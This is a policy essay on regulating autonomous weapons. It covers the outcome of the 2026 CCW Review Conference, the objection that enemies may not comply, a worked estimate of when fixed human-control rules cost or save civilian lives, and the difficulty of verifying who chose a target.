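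The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

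The conference instead gave the government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

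Both reactions are fair. The experts previously had to formulate elements, and now they have to produce an instrument. But any state that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can also refuse to adopt one in 2028. Until then, commanders have to follow the draft only if their government puts it into its orders.

States that want stricter rules could negotiate elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini recall that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about this way. A separate treaty could set strong limits without American or Russian consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.

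### Enemies who do not comply

The most common objection to fixed limits is that a government may accept one in peacetime but abandon it when an enemy without such a limit masses troops on its border. Around 160 states joined the mine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

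An enemy's refusal to accept a new restriction affects how much military advantage an army loses by accepting it, but for the proposals considered here, the loss is smaller than the objection implies. Jamming is the strongest practical reason for autonomy in Ukraine, and neither Amoroso and Tamburrini nor the ICRC would forbid the software that Ukrainian interviewees credited with raising hit rates, which follows a target chosen by a pilot. An army would mainly lose the ability to let weapons search for their own targets where civilians live. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, it would lose that ability elsewhere too.

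An air force that is forbidden to send a Harpy-type munition after radars in towns may have to leave some of them unattacked, which gives enemy commanders a reason to put more radars there. A treaty could counter this by making it easier to punish the use of civilians as shields, but that would not help the air force during the attack.

### When a fixed rule costs lives

Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If so, fixed limits would prevent some attacks that save civilians. In the invented city attack, for example, attacking without contact kills 0.16 more civilians on average than attacking with operator approval when the launcher poses no immediate threat, but it saves 2.54 lives when the launcher is about to fire on a town.

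Letting commanders cut contact whenever they declared an emergency would save lives overall if more than about 6 per cent of the emergencies were real, since 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 2.54) is 0.059. The threshold rises to about 18 per cent if the calculation includes people killed near correctly hit launchers and an operator's ability to wait until people nearby have moved away. In that case, the fixed rule would be safer only if commanders were wrong or dishonest more than four times out of five.

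This is a strong argument against an absolute rule, but it depends on the munition performing as well as expected. If the munition hit a wrong target in 20 per cent of attacks instead of 5, the threshold would be about 40 per cent. Pressure can also make emergencies seem common. Israeli officers described lowering Lavender's threshold on days with too few targets, following orders that treated the shortage as a problem to solve.

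States could keep a fixed rule and still allow for the town case, because Amoroso and Tamburrini's method would let them write a narrow exception in advance. It might cover a named munition that had passed tests in similar streets, used against a launcher whose crew were visibly preparing to fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably object, since they reject level 5 for almost every use. But the exception would excuse a loss of control only to prevent an attack that would kill people, so it would not cover a commander who simply wanted to destroy the launcher that day.

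### Checking who chose the target

A requirement for human control is harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers, because inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether an operator approved its last strike. The only difference between a weapon that complies with the rules and one that breaks them may be software, which a technician can change in minutes. An army could show inspectors a drone with a working link to its operator, then switch off the link in combat.

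Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states notify one another of each weapon for which they want an exception and explain why it qualifies. They also take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep a record of each attack. An international organisation could ask for the record if it had enough evidence to suspect that a weapon had acted without the required control.

The record of an attack that needs approval could include the picture the operator saw, the time of the decision and the command that followed. Investigators could then detect a unit that approved every target in two seconds. But the army under suspicion would hold the records and might delete or forge them. It could also refuse to release them because they would show an enemy how its weapons work.

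Battlefield evidence can fill part of the gap. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell from the wreckage that the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator. This method doesn't work if the weapon had a link and its operator turned it off. Some of the ICRC's limits are easier to check, because anyone can see that a strike hit a bridge or landed in a crowded street. Investigators would still have to prove that software had chosen the target.

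Weak verification gives more reason to expect cheating than to reject a rule altogether. States already accept many wartime duties that nobody can inspect, including the duty to take feasible precautions. A fixed limit would at least give an honest army's lawyers a clear answer when a commander asks to cut the control link to a weapon over a town, and a soldier who saw the order would know it was unlawful.
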